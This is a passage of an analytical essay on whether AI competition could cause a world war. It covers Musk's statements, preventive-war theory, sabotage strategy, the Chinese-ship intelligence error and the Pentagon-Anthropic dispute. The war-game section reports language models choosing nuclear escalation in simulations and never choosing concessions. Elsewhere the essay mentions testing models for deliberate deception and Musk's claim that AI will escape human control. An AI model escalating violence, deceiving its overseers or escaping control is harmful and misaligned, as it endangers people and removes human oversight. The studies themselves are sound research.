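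Musk also had less to lose from a slowdown than if he had been leading, because a company that is behind can use the extra time to catch up. On 9 July he had conceded that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). His position behind Anthropic cannot fully explain the September appeal, though, because Amodei was asking for a slowdown while Anthropic was ahead.

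Trump rejected the idea within two days, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). On 14 September Musk told a conference in Los Angeles that the mutual testing should cover "three or four" Chinese companies as well as the main American ones. He wanted the tests to check for deliberate deception and help with building biological or nuclear weapons, among other things, as International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026) reports.

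### Did he join the race he warned about?

Much of the case against Musk comes from his own statements. He told The Economist that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic had split off from OpenAI, and that his actions had "really accelerated AI", which he had not intended. Since everything seemed to lead to faster AI, he said, he could be sad about it or "join the club", and his philosophy now was to "enjoy the ride". A year earlier, at the launch of the Grok 4 model, he had said he would want to be there to see what AI did even if it turned out badly for humanity, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

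In August 2026 Musk told staff at Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion, that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build it before other companies did. He was applying the reasoning of a race between countries to companies. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) summarises an account of the meeting by the technology news site The Information.

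Musk's 2017 warning was about competition between nations, so a company can compete with OpenAI without doing what he warned against. But a laboratory with a Pentagon contract also strengthens its country.

The defence of Musk starts from his belief that nobody can stop AI. On this view, staying out achieves nothing, while someone who owns a leading laboratory can influence how the others behave. He said in July that the only thing left was to reduce the chance of a bad outcome. He asked for restraint in 2017, 2023 and 2026. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, he still said that AI "could kill us all", according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk's 4 court words just changed the AI debate*. In the Cruz interview he had put the risk of annihilation at about 10% within ten years, so he was not hiding the danger to sell his product.

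This belief could also explain what he said at Cursor. The first company to build such an AI could shape its values before losing control of it. That would answer Landymore's objection that it cannot matter who builds AI first if it will escape human control anyway. Musk told The Economist that AI should above all be curious and seek the truth, and that it would then probably care about humanity. But his argument also requires that his company would instill these values better than its rivals. Landymore points out that Musk did not argue for this and that Grok once called itself Hitler. Musk had also praised Anthropic in July, calling Amodei "very principled", which makes it hard to see why humanity needs SpaceX to build it first.

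A deeper problem with the defence is that Musk says both that nobody can stop AI and that his own decisions sped it up. If founding one laboratory changed the pace, founding another probably did too, and staying out would have had some effect. He could reply that somebody else would have done the same a year or two later, but a delay of that length is what people who call for a slowdown are asking for.

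Musk's dealings with Anthropic fit either account. SpaceX rents Anthropic the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, for roughly $1.25 billion a month, according to the Miami Herald. When a user of X suggested that he could "kill" Anthropic by cutting it off, Musk said he would not. If he were determined to finish first, he would be unlikely to supply computing power to the leader, although $15 billion a year is a good reason to do so anyway.

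Musk has been more consistent about countries than about companies. In 2026 he has wanted Chinese laboratories included in any safety arrangement and has not panicked at the thought of a Chinese lead, which fits the view in his 2017 tweet. As the owner of a laboratory, he has mostly asked for restraint that would bind everyone at once. He could let Anthropic or a Chinese rival test the next version of Grok before its release without waiting for other companies to do the same, but in September he was still presenting such testing as something all the companies should do together.

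## Could competition over AI cause a world war?

### Why a state might fight before it falls behind

Musk's calls for restraint assume that rivalry over AI is dangerous, and the theory of preventive war offers the best reason to think so. The political scientist James Fearon set out its modern form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He argued that because war destroys lives and wealth, two governments that roughly agree on who would win would both be better off with a settlement that reflects the expected outcome. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* takes from Fearon two explanations for why governments sometimes fail to reach one. The first is that they hide their real strength and bluff about it. The second is a commitment problem that arises when power is shifting, because the side that is growing stronger cannot be trusted to keep today's bargain. Delaney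 thinks the commitment problem in particular creates a serious risk of war before one state develops AI far beyond human ability.

Suppose everything at stake between the two states is worth 1. The declining state would win a war today with probability p, but a later war only with a smaller probability q. Fighting today is worth p minus its own war losses. If it waits, the rising state will demand more and leave it at most q plus the rising state's own war losses, because the rising state would rather fight than leave it more. The declining state therefore gains by fighting now if p minus q exceeds the two sides' combined war losses. This assumes that no concession the rising state makes today could make up for what the declining state would have to give up later.

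Suppose p is 0.5 and q is 0.2, a drop of 0.3. If war costs each side 0.1, the combined cost is 0.2. Attacking now is worth 0.4 to the declining state, while the best deal it can expect later is worth 0.3, so it attacks. If war costs each side 0.4, the combined cost is 0.8. Attacking is then worth only 0.1, and the rising state would later concede up to 0.6 rather than fight, so many deals would be better for both sides than war.

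Nuclear weapons matter so much to Musk's claim because they make the losses from a war between great powers enormous. Since q cannot fall below zero, it can drop by at most 0.5 in this example. If the two sides' combined losses from war were 0.8, no lead in AI would justify a preventive war unless it also reduced those losses.

Data on past arms races support Musk's warning less than one might expect. Michael Wallace, whose definition of an arms race Scharre used, examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965 in *Arms Races and Escalation: Some New Evidence* (1979). Paul Diehl repeated the analysis with 86 disputes in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983) and got a very different result.

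| Study | Disputes after an arms race | Of these, ended in war | Other disputes | Of these, ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 12 | 3 (25%) | 74 | 10 (14%) |

Much of the difference comes from the world wars. Wallace counted a war among many powers once for each pair of enemies, so the two world wars made up a large part of his 26 wars. Diehl merged such entries and also measured military build-ups differently. His way of counting seems better, since Germany's wars with Britain and France in 1914 were hardly independent. But it leaves only 12 disputes that followed an arms race, and one fewer war would have lowered the share that became wars from 25% to 17%.

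Neither man's figures can show that arming caused the wars, because governments also arm when they expect to fight. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before 1914 and then went to war, while the United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear weapons for four decades without fighting each other directly. When Scharre checked, spending on military AI did not meet Wallace's definition of an arms race, so both studies are at best a rough guide to the risk from competition over AI.

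### Sabotage between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply preventive reasoning to AI. They expect a state that sees its rival close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, to sabotage the rival's project rather than wait. The sabotage might begin with covert operations that spoil a training run and escalate as far as physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, because neither side would dare to seek a monopoly if the other would sabotage the attempt. They describe this as what states will do by default and say they are not advocating attacks.

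Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, doubted that this would keep the peace. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr later developed the criticism in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that there is no obvious moment to strike, so each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might start a war over a misreading. He thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards, because peace then depended on each side knowing that a first strike would not prevent retaliation, whereas this scheme depends on constant readiness to strike first.

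Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets applies less to covert sabotage, where a few well-placed faults might be enough. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010 without starting a war. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a country that lost its most important AI project might respond more forcefully.

Karl Mueller, also of RAND, says in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that an AI race can lead to war only if it gives leaders a motive to use force and deterrence then fails to stop them. He considers preventive attack the most relevant route, and notes that an attacker who expects to remain unidentified is hard to deter with threats of retaliation. But he points out that China may not want to stop American progress, because it could let American companies do the expensive work,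 steal the results, and try to put them to use faster.

Mueller and three colleagues summed up their view in the title of a 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*. Musk could still be right that competition over AI is the most likely cause of a world war, and RAND researchers still think the risk is worth preparing for. In 2026 RAND published Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" proposal, under which the United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country was ahead in AI.

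### When an AI makes the choice

Musk's second claim was that an AI might start the war itself. Nobody can test this with real weapons, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, is an early study of whether language models escalate conflicts. In each simulation, the same model ran eight nations, which chose from 27 actions over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without any conflict. All five models sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes a model safer and more helpful.

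Those models are now very old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used the much more capable GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, though newer models have since replaced them. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis, six times against each rival model and once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also programmed occasional accidents that replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that suffered the accident knew it was unintended.

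Claude used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a scenario built around fear of a first strike. That was the closest any of these games came to what Musk's tweet described. No model ever chose any of the eight options that offered some kind of concession, including surrender.

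Payne's scenarios probably encouraged some of this aggression. In one, a rising power learned that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude repeated those words as a reason to act. Every game also had a winner. Payne had no human players for comparison, but he cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

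The effect of deadlines is more informative than the overall level of violence. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons 17% of the time in open-ended games, but in every game with a deadline. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features. Even so, a military that tested a model without time pressure could badly misjudge how the model would act in a crisis.

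A game cannot show that a model will ever have the power to launch anything. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published in AI Frontiers, predicts that no AI will start one soon and presents people as the greater concern. Payne's results are therefore more relevant to the advice a model might give a commander than to Musk's scenario of an AI acting alone.

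### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as an intelligence report that looked like any other, and it circulated within the military.

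Military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources thought the report had "almost started a war".

The whole account rests on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. If the sources are right, this was a failure of a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or suggests actions but leaves the decision to a person. One person trusted the chatbot's answer, and others ordered the operation. No AI chose to strike, so the case is poor evidence for Musk's second claim.

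It is better evidence that rivalry can lead to haste. Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind in military AI if it might one day have to fight China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. In January, Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up AI adoption and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Competition with China had helped to give analysts chatbots before the military had a common way to check the chatbots' answers.

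It is much less certain that boarding the ship would have led to war. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but no war followed, and people had made that mistake without AI. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if someone had been killed. Even then, leaders in Beijing and Washington would have had to decide to escalate. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, which suggests that, despite the source's "almost," people would have had to make several more decisions before the two countries went to war.

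### Can governments take AI from companies?

Musk's third claim, that governments would obtain companies' AI "at gunpoint, if necessary", has some precedent. In 1944 American soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his Chicago office after he defied the government in a labour dispute. But when President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got the mills back.

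The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is the closest recent test of Musk's warning. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) describes how the company challenged the designation in court.

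The courts reached conflicting results, partly because the government had made two designations under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

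This was severe legal and commercial pressure, but not seizure, since Anthropic kept its models and was free to sue. A government that labels a company a risk is rejecting its products, whereas Musk expected the government to take them. The military had been getting what it wanted by contract. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as one part of a much larger system at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

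Musk could reply that peacetime courts are a poor guide to what a government would do in a world war, as the soldiers at Montgomery Ward suggest. China also has less need to use force, since its 2017 intelligence law already requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. So far, though, governments have insisted on access to private AI, as Musk predicted, but have not taken it at gunpoint.

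### How sudden and visible a lead would be

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash list the conditions that would tempt a state to attack. They find that the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages" (quoted in the newsletter Import AI), and if they expect the change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last.

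Mazarr thinks superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and that discoveries will take years to turn into factories and weapons. DeepSeek's quick release of a rival to OpenAI's reasoning model fits his view, but AI that improves itself might not. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a country with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with its rival's AI development and extend that lead. The paper also predicts that China will follow American progress closely, which would give Beijing some warning.

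More warning does not always make states safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that threats of sabotage keep the peace only if governments can monitor each other's AI projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival states to get in. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Mueller, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close the other side is.

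Fearon's model suggests that a government is most tempted to attack when it sees a rival's decisive lead coming, believes it cannot catch up and still has time to strike. A state that discovers the lead only when it is complete has lost the chance to attack, and one that is falling behind slowly has little reason to.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

Thirty years later, Fearon returned to the subject in an essay in that collection and concluded that AGI would probably not undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, and the defender could add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because a desperate state could smuggle bombs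 into its enemy's cities.

Edward Geist, another RAND researcher, thinks AI may do more to help the side that is hiding than the side that is searching, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

In the earlier example, war costs each side 0.4, and the rising state would leave its rival up to 0.6 rather than fight. If AI made the rising state immune to retaliation, its own cost would fall to zero and it would leave only 0.2. The declining state should still wait, because an attack today would be worth just 0.1. It would gain by attacking only if q also fell below 0.1, meaning that it expected to lose both its deterrent and almost any chance of winning.

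Leaders might believe this even if Fearon is right that it is false. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that a state which thinks its deterrent is about to become useless may feel it has to strike first. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. He names Taiwan among the places where nuclear powers might care enough to run that risk.

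### How much authority militaries give to AI

American commanders say that people still make the decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said so when he confirmed that the command was using AI in the Iran war. Much of the work AI does is clerical. For example, Manila Bulletin's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Air Force special operations troops used AI to turn top secret intelligence into a less classified version within seconds, so that drone operators could see it.

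Admiral Frank Bradley leads US Special Operations Command, whose analyst misidentified the ship's cargo. Bradley wants more care as AI moves closer to the use of force. He accepts that AI could select targets but said people must be confident it will "deliver violence only where we intend", according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026).

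The rules for using AI with nuclear weapons are less settled than the promises suggest. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that he knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether AI should be used in nuclear command and control. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) also reports that experts fear decisions about nuclear and conventional weapons are becoming harder to keep separate. If so, even a model that advises only on conventional targets could affect whether a war becomes nuclear.

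Requiring humans to make the decisions would not have prevented the error over the Chinese ship, because humans were already making them throughout. The operation stopped because officials went back to the original intelligence. CNN found that the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for checking AI output.
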